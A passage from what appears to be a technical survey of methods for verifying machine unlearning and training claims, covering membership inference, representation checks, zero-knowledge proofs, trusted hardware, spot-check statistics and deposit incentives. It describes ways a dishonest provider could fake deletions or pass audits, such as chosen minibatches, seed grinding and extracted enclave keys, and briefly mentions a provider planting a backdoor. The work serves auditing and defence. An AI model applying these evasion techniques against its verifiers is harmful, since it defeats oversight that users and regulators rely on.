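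This takes a lot of preparation. In a CIFAR-10 test in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, preparing 16 shadow models for a method called LiRA took nearly six hours, although each check then took less than two seconds. Sommer and colleagues object that a user would need similar data, knowledge of the target's architecture and about as much computing power as the provider. For a large commercial model, few verifiers outside rival developers could meet those requirements. Sommer and colleagues also consider the method inaccurate for ordinary, unmarked examples.

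Even an accurate score is hard to interpret after a deletion. *TrustErase* (Hendrix, Russo and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of removing one class of images from a model. A high score in its results means that membership inference still classifies the removed images as training data.

| What the provider did | Score, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on the remaining classes, CIFAR-10 | Score, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
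| Nothing | 0.963 | 97.1% | 0.816 |
| Retrained without the class | 0.140 | 96.5% | 0.308 |
| Trained on random labels | 0.000 | 96.7% | 0.000 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 21.4% | 0.000 |
| Boundary Expand (another approximate method) | 0.000 | 97.8% | 0.994 |

A verifier that looked for the lowest score would rank honest retraining below several methods that never retrain. One of them, gradient ascent, had ruined the CIFAR-10 model. Boundary Expand scored 0.000 on CIFAR-10 and 0.994 on CIFAR-100, although the CIFAR-100 model no longer classified any of the removed images correctly. A drop in the score shows that the provider changed how the model responds to those images, which it can do without retraining. The proper comparison is with the score of a model retrained without the data, but a verifier who had such a model would have little need for the test.

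Accuracy on the deleted examples is no better a guide. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, models actually retrained without a random tenth of their data still classified 93% of the deleted CIFAR-10 images correctly, because they had learned from similar ones. If the person's example in the 6,000-step run is a handwritten 7, a model retrained on the other 59,999 examples will almost certainly still classify it as a 7.

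*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* reports that a provider can pass tests of a model's outputs without unlearning anything. The mean success rate was 97.0% for requests to delete a whole class and 97.7% for requests to delete individual examples.

### Searching for what remains

Xue and colleagues divide unlearning tests into behavioural ones, which use a model's responses, and parametric ones, which use its weights or the training process. Planted examples and membership inference are behavioural, while rerunning a training record is parametric.

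Other behavioural tests search more actively for leftover knowledge. One makes tiny changes to deleted images and checks whether the model still gives its old predictions, but the verifier needs access to the weights to find those changes. Another looks for prompts that still make an image generator produce the forgotten content. A verifier can also measure how quickly the model relearns the deleted data, on the theory that it will relearn the data faster if it never lost them.

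These searches are better at disproving a deletion claim than proving one. If a prompt brings back a picture the model was supposed to forget, that casts doubt on the provider's claim, but a failed search may only mean that the verifier searched badly. Xue and colleagues also cite evidence that a model can pass one test and fail another, which lets a provider report only the tests it passed. The verifier should therefore choose the tests and the pass marks before the provider submits the model.

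Hendrix and colleagues propose a way to audit the weights of a released model. Their method trains one set of shared weights along with several small matrices, each of which makes the model behave as if it had forgotten something different. An authority that holds the private original matrices can check which one the released model contains, which would catch a provider that released the wrong version. The audit doesn't show that the data's influence was removed from the shared weights, which are still trained on all the data.

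### Looking inside the model

*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* proposes comparing the internal representations of the original and unlearned models, meaning the lists of numbers that their layers compute from an input. The verifier needs to run both models in software that exposes these numbers, and needs the deleted examples and some retained ones. It doesn't need the weights, the gradients or the training logs. The check works as follows:

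1. The verifier randomly picks as many retained examples as there are deleted ones. If the request covers individual examples, the retained ones come from the same classes.
2. For each example, it measures four differences between the models: which units are active, how far the representation has changed direction, which reference examples are its nearest neighbours, and how much its closeness to examples of its own class has dropped.
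3. For each measure $j$, it averages the scores $S_j$ over the $n$ deleted examples and subtracts the average over the $n$ retained ones:

$$G_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{deleted}} S_j(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{retained}} S_j(x)$$

4. It shuffles the labels "deleted" and "retained" 1,000 times and recalculates the gaps, to see how large they get by chance.
5. It divides each gap by its chance variation and accepts the deletion if the second-largest result exceeds what about 95% of the shuffles produce. One unusual measure is therefore not enough.

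The retained examples are matched controls for general drift. Without them, the share of correct decisions fell from 99.1% to 84.2% for whole classes and from 95.7% to 77.4% for individual examples.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and FaceScrub, a collection of face photographs. The check accepted 98.9% of whole-class deletions and 94.9% of individual-example deletions, averaged over retraining, SISA and four approximate methods. It rejected 99.5% of submissions that only imitated the outputs expected after a whole-class deletion, and 99.8% of those that did the same for individual examples. Each check took about four seconds on CIFAR-10.

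These results are good against a provider that leaves the representations unchanged, but much less reassuring against one that deletes only part of the requested data. When the provider deleted three quarters of it, the check still accepted 84% of whole-class claims and 65% of individual-example claims, so a provider could keep the most valuable quarter and have a better than even chance of passing.

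Acceptance also doesn't mean that the data's influence is gone. The check accepted about 94% of individual-example deletions by amnesiac machine learning, even though that method leaves traces of the data. Acceptance shows that something specific happened to the deleted examples inside the model. In one control experiment, the provider trained further on the examples it was supposed to delete. The check still accepted about 7% of the individual-example claims, although nobody had designed that training to deceive it.

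The check is also limited by the number of deleted examples. The main individual-example requests covered a tenth of the training data, or 5,000 images for CIFAR-10, and the smallest covered 1%. With one deleted example and one control, there are only two ways to assign the labels, so shuffling the labels can't show that a gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The person in the running example would need a different design, with many more controls. All the experiments used image classifiers, so we don't know how well the check works on language models.

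The experiments also do not include a provider that knows about the check and designs a model to pass it. Such a provider would have to change at least two of the four measures for the deleted examples while keeping the knowledge it wanted to hide. The paper argues that the direct way to do this is to produce a properly unlearned model and then train the dishonest one to resemble it, which would take more computation than honest unlearning. The verifier also keeps its choice of controls secret until the provider has submitted the model.

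The extra cost may not deter a provider determined to keep valuable data. Nobody has shown that copying an unlearned model is the cheapest attack, either. As with a training record, the verifier also needs separate proof that customers get the audited model.

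## Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

A verifier who reruns training steps gets to see much of the data. With a zero-knowledge proof of training, the trainer keeps its data and weights secret. It publishes commitments to both, along with a proof that an agreed training program turns one into the other. Write $c_D$ and $c_w$ for the two commitments, $M$ for the settings and $s$ for the seed. The trainer proves that it knows a dataset $D$ and weights $w_T$ for which

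$$\text{Com}(D) = c_D, \qquad \text{Com}(w_T) = c_w, \qquad w_T = \text{Train}(D, M, s)$$

The proof is complete, and a false statement has only a negligible chance of passing. A white-box trainer, who knows every checkpoint and seed, can't improve that chance because the guarantee depends on cryptographic assumptions, not on the trainer's ignorance. The trainer can still benefit from choosing which true statement to prove.

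### One gradient step

Take a model with a single weight $w$, which predicts $y$ by multiplying $x$ by $w$, and let the loss be half the squared error. With $w = 2$, $x = 3$, $y = 5$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction is 6, the error is 1, the gradient is 3, and the new weight $w'$ is 1.7. The trainer can prove this step without revealing the numbers:

1. The trainer commits to $w$, to $x$ and $y$, and to $w'$. Each commitment includes some random padding, so that nobody can guess the numbers and test the guess.
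2. Both sides write the step as equations, called constraints, that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication:

$$p = wx, \qquad e = p - y, \qquad g = ex, \qquad 10w' = 10w - g$$

3. The trainer works out the intermediate values (6, 1 and 3), commits to them as well, and combines the constraints into one equation between polynomials. The verifier picks a random point, and the trainer proves that the two sides agree there.
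4. The verifier checks this short proof against the commitments, without learning any of the numbers.

If the trainer claimed a new weight of 1.8, the last constraint would read 18 = 17, and the two polynomials would differ. Different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the chance of missing the lie is therefore about $d$ divided by the number of points the verifier can pick from. There are often around $2^{256}$ such points. In practice, a hash of the messages so far usually replaces the verifier's random choice, so anyone can check the proof later.

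A step of a real network involves far more constraints. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes two techniques that keep the work manageable. The first is the sumcheck protocol, which helps with matrix products because each entry is a long sum. It checks a sum of $2^n$ terms in $n$ short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. The second is a table of inputs and correct outputs for functions that are hard to build from additions and multiplications, such as exponentials. The trainer proves that every pair it used is in the table.

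To cover a whole run, the trainer uses the committed $w'$ from each step as the committed $w$ for the next. Some systems also fold the proofs of all the steps into one. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the final proof is 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop checks it in about 0.18 seconds.

These proofs use whole numbers modulo a large prime, so the order of addition makes no difference. The verifier needs no error tolerance and doesn't have to decide whether a discrepancy comes from rounding or forgery. But training on GPUs normally uses floating point, so to use an existing proof system, the trainer must convert the model to fixed-point numbers, which are whole multiples of some small unit. The proof then covers the converted calculation, which may give slightly different weights from the original.

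### Proving times and model sizes

Several recent systems prove LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes a model's existing weights and trains a small set of added ones. The times below come from different hardware and settings, and each is for a single step, except in the last row.

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | A LoRA step, including the gradients and the update | 13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, on one GPU |
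| The same system, measured by Xia and colleagues | A LoRA step on 2,048 tokens | 13 billion weights | 327 seconds, on one GPU |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | A LoRA step on 2,048 tokens | Not reported | 17–31 seconds, on two to four GPUs |
| Wang and colleagues | A training step on 50 examples | A network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs | 0.94 seconds, on an ordinary processor |
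| *zkLLMPoT* | The loss of a finished model on 512 tokens | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds, on one GPU |

At 249 seconds a step, proving 6,000 LoRA steps for a 13-billion-weight model would take one GPU about 17 days. Xia and colleagues put the proving time at about a thousand times that of the training step. Proving steps that update every weight is harder still. *zkLLMPoT* lists the Kaizen system as taking about 15 minutes per step for an image-recognition network with 10 million weights, or about two months for 6,000 steps. A trainer with more machines can prove steps in parallel, but the total computation stays the same.

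The last row of the table involves no training steps. Its 131 seconds is the sum of separate benchmarks for individual operations on synthetic numbers.

Memory limits can make a proof impossible. The prover has to account for every intermediate value, and one LoRA step on a 7-billion-weight model produces about 2.9 terabytes of them. The computation fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the program handles one layer at a time. Checking a proof can also be slow. Xia and colleagues measured Liao and colleagues' system and found that verification took 14–31% as long as proving.

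Once the trainer has proved that the committed weights came from the committed data, an auditor can ask further questions about them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the trainer proves the answer to a question the auditor chooses. For instance, a regulator could learn how many training examples contain a certain phrase without seeing any of them.

### Proving a deletion

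Eisenhofer and colleagues built a deletion protocol on proofs of this kind. The trainer and the data owners first agree on three functions, which initialise the model, train it and unlearn examples. After each update, the trainer publishes a new commitment and a proof. The commitment contains four hashes, one each for the model, any other information the functions need, a list $D$ of the examples in use, and a list $U$ of the deleted ones.

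In a proof of training, the trainer shows that it applied the agreed training function to the new examples, left $U$ unchanged, and added no example that is already in $U$. In a proof of unlearning, the trainer shows that it applied the agreed unlearning function, moved the requested examples from $D$ to $U$, and removed nothing from $U$.

The trainer must then show the person who asked for the deletion that their example is not in $D$. The update proofs guarantee that $D$ and $U$ share no examples, so the trainer only needs to show that the example is in $U$. $U$ is a hash chain, in which each hash is computed from an example and the previous hash. The person recomputes the chain from their own example onward and compares the result with the published hash. This is usually quicker than searching $D$, because far fewer examples have been deleted than remain in use.

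Eisenhofer and colleagues define security with a game in which an adversary plays the trainer. The adversary produces a series of commitments and proofs, and names an example $d$ that it deleted for user $u$. A procedure called an extractor recovers the datasets $D_0, \dots, D_\ell$ that the adversary must have used. The adversary wins if every proof passes and the example disappears at some update $k$ but is back at a later update $\ell$:

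$$(u,d) \in D_{k-1}, \qquad (u,d) \notin D_k, \qquad (u,d) \in D_\ell, \qquad k < \ell$$

The protocol is secure if no feasible adversary wins with more than negligible probability. The deletion puts the example in $U$ at update $k$, and since nothing leaves $U$, it is still there at update $\ell$. The proof for that update shows that $U$ and $D_\ell$ have no example in common, so the example can't be in $D_\ell$. To win, the adversary would have to prove a false statement or find two lists with the same hash.

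This guarantee is narrower than "verifiable unlearning" suggests. The adversary can win only by putting the same record back on the list, so the game doesn't test whether the agreed function removes the example's influence from the weights. Amnesiac machine learning, one of the three methods implemented, leaves traces of the data, but its proofs are as valid as those for retraining.

They measured the overhead on a very small task, training a linear regression for three epochs on 100 examples of 10 numbers each and then deleting 10 of the examples.

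| Task | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Unlearning by retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Unlearning by amnesiac machine learning | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Unlearning by gradient ascent | 53 s | 20 s |
| Absence of one example from the data | Under 1 s | Under 1 s |

A laptop could do this training in well under a second. A verifier who may see the data would do much better to rerun the training, so the proof is worthwhile here only because it keeps the data secret. For a neural network with four hidden units, proving the training took 24 minutes. Another version of the proof system cuts the checking time to under a second, but proving then takes about 34 minutes and each user needs about 8 minutes of one-time preparation.

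Someone also has to check the proofs of all later updates. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest that the honest users share this work or leave it to an auditor they trust.

### Correct steps on misleading minibatches

A trainer can forge a deletion if the proof shows only that each step was computed correctly on a minibatch from the permitted data. Suppose the trainer of the 6,000-step model retrains without the person's example. At each step, it tries many minibatches drawn from the other 59,999 examples and trains on the one that brings the weights closest to the old checkpoint. The proof passes because the arithmetic is correct and the data are permitted. If the search goes well, the new model closely resembles the one it was supposed to replace.

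Forging a training record is harder when the verifier requires an exact proof than when it reruns steps and accepts small differences in the weights. If small differences are accepted, the trainer can keep the old checkpoints and change only the minibatch lists. An exact proof forces the trainer to continue from the slightly different weights that the substitute minibatches produce, unless a substitute gives exactly the same update, which Baluta and colleagues ruled out at every checkpoint they sampled. The trainer therefore has to do a full retraining run as well as search for substitutes and generate the proofs. This would make sense for a trainer determined to keep the data's influence, but not for one who wants to save computing.

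In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) warn that a trainer who picks the random seed can also bias the model while running the training algorithm correctly. Instead of proving that the algorithm was run correctly, they propose proving that the final weights are close to the optimal ones, however the trainer reached them. The size of the statement to be proved doesn't depend on the number of training steps. The method works for convex problems, where training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Training a deep network is not a convex problem, so the method can't be used there.

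The alternative is to take the choice of minibatches away from the trainer. Wang and colleagues propose a verifiable random function, which uses the trainer's secret key to turn an input into a random-looking number and a proof that the number is correct. These numbers decide which examples go into each minibatch. If a random minibatch has a probability $p$ of being a good enough substitute, the chance that at least one of $n$ minibatches will do is

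$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p$, the chance that a minibatch matches, is one in a million, a trainer limited to the 600 minibatches of an epoch has a 0.06% chance of finding a match. A trainer that can combine the examples in any way almost certainly has matches available, but it still has to find them. Wang and colleagues prove only that random sampling makes forging less likely. They don't establish how small $p$ is for approximate matches, because it depends on the model, the data and how close a match the trainer needs.

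Because the trainer holds the secret key, it can compute the numbers before anyone else. If it can also choose the inputs or register several keys, it can try many data orders and keep the most convenient one. To prevent this, the trainer should register its key before the deletion request, and the input should then come from a public source, such as a later blockchain entry.

Wang and colleagues are not quite right to criticise Eisenhofer and colleagues' protocol for working only when every step uses the whole dataset. Eisenhofer and colleagues trained on one example at a time and included the seed in the settings agreed at the start. But they allow the trainer to generate those settings, so the trainer may still get to pick the seed.

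Instead of moving examples between lists, Wang and colleagues commit to the dataset once and give each example $i$ a bit $b_i$, which is 1 if the example is in use and 0 if it has been deleted. For a step on the whole dataset, the gradient becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i b_i} \sum_i b_i\, \nabla L(w; x_i, y_i)$$

Deleted examples, whose bits are 0, contribute nothing. The trainer must multiply each new set of bits by the previous one, so a bit that has become 0 stays 0. Keeping the bits secret hides how many examples the trainer has deleted and which ones. The bits can also apply to parts of an example, for instance to remove only the pixels that show a face. In tests, the bits increased the number of constraints by about 1.6% for a linear regression and 0.17% for a small neural network.

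The proofs are 192 bytes long and take 0.2 seconds to check, but the proof system needs a trusted setup, in which someone generates secret numbers and then destroys them. Anyone who kept those numbers could prove false statements, so the verifier shouldn't let the trainer run the setup alone. Eisenhofer and colleagues avoided this risk by using a proof system that doesn't need one.

### A proposal for frontier models

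The largest models that existing systems can handle are far smaller than the ones regulators worry about most. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a design for models the size of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. It would check the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs actually carried out, in four stages:

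1. Before training, the trainer commits to a description of the training procedure, the starting weights and the dataset.
2. At every step, the trainer publishes hashes of six arrays of numbers in each layer. Each hash is the top of a Merkle tree, which hashes values in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on. The trainer can later reveal one value out of a billion and link it to the published hash with about 30 other hashes.
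3. A device on the network hashes the traffic between the machines, which makes it harder to invent hashes for a run that never took place.
4. When an auditor challenges a step, the trainer reruns it and proves that randomly chosen numbers are correct and match the published hashes.

To check floating-point arithmetic, the proof splits each number into its sign, exponent and fraction and verifies that the chip rounded the result correctly. This takes about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition. Rounding also interferes with a well-known shortcut for checking a matrix product $C = AB$, in which the verifier picks a random vector $r$ and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. In floating point, the two sides round differently, so a correct product can fail the check.

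Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues check a sample of the entries instead. If a share $f$ of the entries is wrong, a sample of $k$ misses all of them with probability

$$(1-f)^k$$

The proof checks $k = 4{,}605$ randomly chosen entries exactly and gives only a statistical guarantee about the rest. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about $10^{-20}$, but if only one in 10,000 is wrong, it is 63%.

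Few of the figures in the proposal come from experiments:

| Part of the design | Status | Result or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight GPUs | 1.6–8.2% more time, rising with the length of the text |
| Exchanging data repeatably when GPUs in one machine split each layer | Measured | Existing settings lose 64–89% of the bandwidth for large messages |
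| Hashing during training | Estimated from a trial version | 0.5–1.5% more time |
| Proving one full step for 405 billion weights | Estimated | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, about $14,000 |
| Answering an auditor's challenges throughout a $100 million run | Estimated | About $326,000 |
| Proving a language model's gradients in floating point | Not yet demonstrated | |
| Matching network traffic to the model's numbers | Unsolved | |

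The title of the paper by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues claims more than this evidence supports. They call the missing proof of the gradients their highest-risk milestone and say that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. They expect a working system within about 36 months, but that depends on progress on thirteen open problems.

The proving estimate is also for a batch of 2,048 tokens, while each training step of the much smaller Open-1B used about 4.7 million. Larger batches would take more computation to prove, because each entry in a weight's gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the batch. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

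The trainer also picks the seed for shuffling the data, so a deletion claim under this design would still need a seed that someone else sets after the deletion request.

### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware can check training with much less computation than cryptographic proofs. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a processor, designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs inside it. As the processor loads the training program, it hashes the code to produce a measurement. At the end of the run, the program supplies hashes of the data and the final weights. The processor signs these hashes and the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, producing a signed statement called an attestation.

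The verifier checks that the signature traces back to a genuine chip, that the measurement matches the agreed program, and that the other hashes match the trainer's commitments. Eisenhofer and colleagues note that such a signed statement could replace the cryptographic proofs in their protocol. Weng and colleagues used Intel's version of this hardware, SGX, for their deletion proofs. The enclave runs the training directly in ordinary floating point, so nobody has to turn it into constraints.

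With trusted hardware, the verifier must trust the manufacturer to have designed the chip properly, protected its keys and certified only genuine chips. It must also trust whoever wrote the enclave's software. Eisenhofer and colleagues raise practical concerns too, including enclaves' limited memory, their suitability for training on GPUs, and the vendor's availability to sign when needed.

Governments checking compliance with a treaty may find it hard to trust the manufacturer of the secure chips, since one of those governments may have power over it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a handful of companies control the designs of such chips. They estimate that new chips built for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

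Attestation doesn't prevent misleading minibatches either. If the agreed program takes its seed from the trainer, the trainer can search for a seed that produces the minibatches it wants and still get a valid signature. Even if the enclave generates the seed, the trainer might stop any run it dislikes and start again, so the verifier would need a record of every run, including abandoned ones.

The threat model changes most when the trainer keeps the machine in its own building. A remote attacker can only send instructions to the processor, but a trainer with physical access can also open the case, attach probes to the memory, measure the chip's power use, or disturb its voltage to cause errors, and can keep trying for months. Eisenhofer and colleagues list side channels, such as timing or power use that leaks secrets, among the known weaknesses of trusted hardware. Researchers have extracted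 signing keys from commercial processors. A trainer who extracted a key could sign an attestation for a run that never happened, and the verifier would accept it until the manufacturer revoked the key. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't have this weakness, because its soundness doesn't depend on hiding a key from the trainer.

The verifier can reduce the risk by having the training done in a data centre that the trainer doesn't control, or by sealing the machines so that tampering leaves visible marks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues face the same choice with the device that hashes network traffic. The auditor can install its own device on the cables, or rely on a network card in the trainer's machine that signs its own reports. They consider the card more vulnerable to tampering with its software or supply chain, but easier to deploy on existing machines. They would use the card for early adopters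 and eventually require the auditor's own device wherever the trainer might be a well-resourced adversary.

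## How many steps to check, and what the record leaves out

A verifier without a cryptographic proof or a chip it trusts has to rerun training steps, and must decide how many. Suppose $f$ steps in the record are false and the verifier checks each step with probability $q$. All the false steps escape with probability $(1-q)^f$, so the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^f$$

In the 6,000-step run, an owner who fakes the deletion of one example has to forge 10 steps. A verifier that checks 1% of the steps catches the lie about 10% of the time. Checking 10% raises this to about 65%, and to reach 95% the verifier must check about 26% of the steps, or roughly 1,550.

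| Share of steps checked | 1 false step | 10 false steps | 300 false steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Almost 100% |
| 26% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |

In practice the verifier reruns whole stretches of training between checkpoints, which changes little. The 10 forged steps fall in 10 of the 60 stretches. If the verifier picks 15 stretches at random, it has a 96% chance of including at least one forged step, and rerunning them takes a quarter of the computation needed to retrain the model.

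Large language models are harder to check because they often train on each document only once, so faking the deletion of one document may take a single false step. A verifier that picks steps at random would have to rerun 95% of the training to be 95% sure of finding that step. If the trainer committed to the data order before the deletion request, the verifier can instead go straight to the step that used the document.

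A completely fabricated record is easy to expose because every part is false, so one check is enough. Zhao and colleagues tried passing off random weights, stolen models and models trained in advance, and all failed even when the verifier checked only one stage. The only attack that sometimes succeeded came from a trainer who had done part of the work honestly.

The verifier has to pick the steps after the trainer has committed to the record, and in a way the trainer can't predict, which rules out always checking the largest updates. *OVIG* derives its choice from a hash of the trainer's commitments and a public value that doesn't exist until after the trainer commits, such as a new block on a blockchain.

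All these figures assume that a false step fails whenever the verifier checks it. If it fails only half the time, checking 26% of the steps catches the 10 forgeries about 75% of the time instead of 95%. If the substitute minibatches fall within the tolerance, even rerunning all 6,000 steps won't expose them. Honest steps can fail too. Before *OVIG* added a safety margin, its highest false-alarm rate on its four test models was 0.433% per check. If false alarms were independent, a verifier making 15 checks at that rate would reject about 6% of honest records.

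### Making lies expensive

A 10% chance of detection may be enough to deter lying if the penalty is large. Suppose a trainer gains $G$ from a lie that passes and loses $L$ from one that fails. With a chance of detection $p$, the trainer can expect to lose by lying when $pL > (1-p)G$. The loss has to be more than nine times the gain if $p$ is 10%, but only just over half the gain if $p$ is 65%. Repeated lies also raise the risk of being caught. A company that forged 30 deletions like the one in the example, and had 1% of the steps checked each time, would have a 95% chance of failing at least one check.

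Zhao and colleagues built their protocol on this reasoning. They aim for incentive security, which means that a verifier may miss some cheating as long as cheating never pays better than honest work. Their adversary is the worker who wants the reward without doing all the work. Let $R$ be the reward, $M$ the cost of honest training, $\rho$ the share of stages that the worker trains honestly, $Q(\rho)$ the chance of passing, and $\gamma R$ the fine for failing. Leaving aside competition between workers, honesty pays best if, for every $\rho$ below 1,

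$$(1-Q(\rho))(1+\gamma)R > (1-\rho)M$$

The left side is a cheater's expected loss, and the right side is what the cheater saves. The reward must also exceed the cost of training, or nobody would take the job.

Suppose training costs $M$, the reward is $2M$, there is no fine, and the verifier checks one random stage. A worker who skips half the stages saves $0.5M$ but has a 50% chance of losing the reward, an expected loss of $M$. The expected loss is twice the saving whatever share the worker skips, so one check is enough to make skipping unprofitable on average.

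Competition makes cheating more tempting, because a worker who skips stages finishes sooner and is more likely to claim the reward first. Without a fine, the number of checks then has to grow with the logarithm of the number of stages. Zhao and colleagues' formula gives 10 checks for a run of 60 stages and 16 for 1,000, assuming that the reward is twice the cost, competition is mild, and false stages always fail when checked. With a fine about as large as the reward, a fixed number of checks is enough for a run of any length. *SEDULity* reduces the temptation in another way, by making part of the pay depend on how many stages the worker trained honestly.

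This reasoning works for lazy workers because the more work they skip, the more false stages there are to find. It works less well for deletions. In the running example, the owner avoids 6,000 steps of retraining by falsifying only 10. Checking one of the 60 stretches at random finds a forgery one time in six, so the check deters the owner only if they would lose more than six times the cost of retraining when caught.

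A trainer may also want a wrong model for its own sake, for instance because it contains a backdoor. Zhao and colleagues leave this case for future work. *OVIG* includes it by adding the private value of the lie, $V$, to the computation it saves, $S$. If a lie fails with probability $p$, honest work fails with probability $\eta$, and the fine is $L$, honesty pays when

$$(p-\eta)(R+L) > S + (1-p)V$$

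Suppose a provider earns $150,000 for a job and would gain $1 million from planting an undetected backdoor, which saves it no computation. If honest work fails the check 0.5% of the time ($\eta$) and the backdoor has a 65% chance of detection, the fine must be at least $393,000 to deter the provider. If the chance of detection is 10%, the fine must be about $9.3 million, and the provider would need to deposit that much in advance. No fine is large enough if the backdoored work is no more likely to fail the check than honest work.

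### Paying verifiers to look

If penalties deter all trainers from cheating, a verifier can save the cost of checking by approving every record unread. Once verifiers do that, cheating becomes profitable again. Zhao and colleagues prove that no payment scheme can keep both sides reliably honest if checking costs something and verifiers report only "success" or "fail".

They give verifiers something to find in honest records. The trainer runs some stages, 20% in the experiments, with one of two alternative seeds and secretly commits to which ones. These stages are valid training, but only someone who reruns them can tell which seed the trainer used. Five verifiers check the same stages. Each earns a payment for every alternative seed it identifies in agreement with the majority, and a fine of twice that amount for a report that disagrees.

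The scheme makes cheating somewhat harder to detect. A trainer can claim that a false stage used one of the alternative seeds, and the verifiers then expose it only half the time. If two of the five verifiers collude with the trainer, they expose it only one time in eight, and the verifiers have to check four times as many stages. When each verifier checked 5% of an honest run, it spent 6.1% of the training time, so the five together spent about 30%. That is a lot for a method whose main attraction is saving computation, though the verifiers could check fewer stages.

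### Disputes between two trainers

A client can also hire two trainers for the same job and investigate only if their results differ. In *Verde*, a referee first finds the training step at which their records diverge. A step consists of thousands of smaller operations, such as matrix multiplications, and each trainer sends a hash for every operation in order. The referee finds the first pair of hashes that differ and looks at what each trainer did there:

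- If the trainers carried out different operations, the referee checks which one the agreed model calls for.
- If they used different inputs, it traces the input back to an earlier result on which both agreed.
- If they got different outputs from the same input, it reruns that one operation.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources that running the model takes, so the client could act as referee on modest hardware. If at least one trainer is honest, the client gets the right result. If both lie, the referee may expose one of them and accept the other's false result.

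*Verde* requires honest trainers to produce results that match bit for bit. Its reproducible arithmetic added 67% to the training time of a language model with a billion weights on one type of GPU and 374% on an older type. Even on the newer GPU, two trainers would use about 3.3 times the computation of a single ordinary run. Yao and colleagues use their error limits to settle disputes about a model's answers without requiring an exact match. The two sides narrow the dispute to one operation, and the loser pays a penalty.

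For a deletion claim, the second trainer would need the remaining 59,999 examples, which may be just as private as the deleted one. The client would also pay for the retraining twice. Refereed disputes make more sense for outsourced jobs on data the client can share.

### What no check of a record shows

A trainer can hand over a complete and accurate record of one training run and still mislead the verifier about what else it did. It might train one model on permitted data and another on forbidden data but declare only the first, and every step of the declared run would pass the verifier's checks.

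Compute accounting is one way to look for undeclared runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes adding up all the work that an operator has declared and the verifier has confirmed, then comparing the total with what the chips could have done. If too little capacity is left over for a forbidden run, none took place. But chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared as $10^{25}$ operations may have taken $1.5 \times 10^{25}$, leaving a gap that looks like a hidden run. An operator could also blame the gap left by a real hidden run on repeated calculations.

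A company may also keep the old model after honestly retraining without someone's data. The new training record doesn't show whether the old file still exists, and a verifier who watches the company erase one copy can't tell whether there are others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that monitoring devices on a cluster's network might confirm that most of its memory holds particular data at a given moment. A verifier could fill the memory with random numbers and ask for them back, which would leave little room for old weights. But this would cover only that cluster, and a company could keep a copy elsewhere, since a model like Open-1B takes up 3.2 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and fits on a memory stick.

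If the trainer has already published the old model, other people have copies that retraining doesn't change. Shavit points out that anyone can copy a model's weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. The trainer can honestly claim only that it has retrained its own model and stopped using and distributing the old one.

### Whether customers get the audited model

A provider could pass an audit with a retrained model and keep serving the old one. Since the provider may recognise a verifier's test questions, it is better to check answers that real customers have received. The provider commits to the weights and signs every answer. The verifier later picks some answers at random, reruns the questions on the committed weights, and compares the results. If the provider used another model for 1% of the answers, and a rerun always revealed the difference, 300 random checks would have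 a 95% chance of finding at least one of those answers.

*EigenAI* (2026) describes a service of this kind, in which the provider pays a deposit. Small groups of verifiers rerun randomly chosen answers as a deterrent, but they can't impose fines. Anyone who formally disputes an answer triggers a larger check, in which a committee reruns it inside enclaves and compares the results byte for byte. If about two thirds of the committee find a mismatch, the provider loses money from its deposit.

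The comparison works only if the two models' answers differ, and retraining without one example rarely changes an answer. The provider should therefore return the model's numerical scores as well as its final answer.

Deposits also deter less than they appear to. A common rule is that cheating doesn't pay if

$$c\alpha S \geq \Delta$$

where $c$ is the chance of a check, $\alpha$ the share of the deposit lost after a failure, $S$ the deposit, and $\Delta$ what the provider saves per answer by using a cheaper model. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, show that this rule fails for a provider that answers many questions. Each failure shrinks the deposit, so the next fine is smaller, but the saving stays the same. If each fine takes 20% of what remains, a deposit of $1,000 is down to $328 after five fines.

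The effect is modest at realistic settings. Shang and colleagues estimate that a cheating provider could earn 1.5% to 8% more than an honest one on three existing services, including *EigenAI*. Taking the whole deposit after one failure would remove the problem, but it would be harsh on a provider that had a technical fault. Shang and colleagues propose checking providers with bad records more often, fining them more heavily and releasing deposits slowly. In simulations, these measures cut the profit from cheating by 31% to 54%.

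### Logging weights on chips

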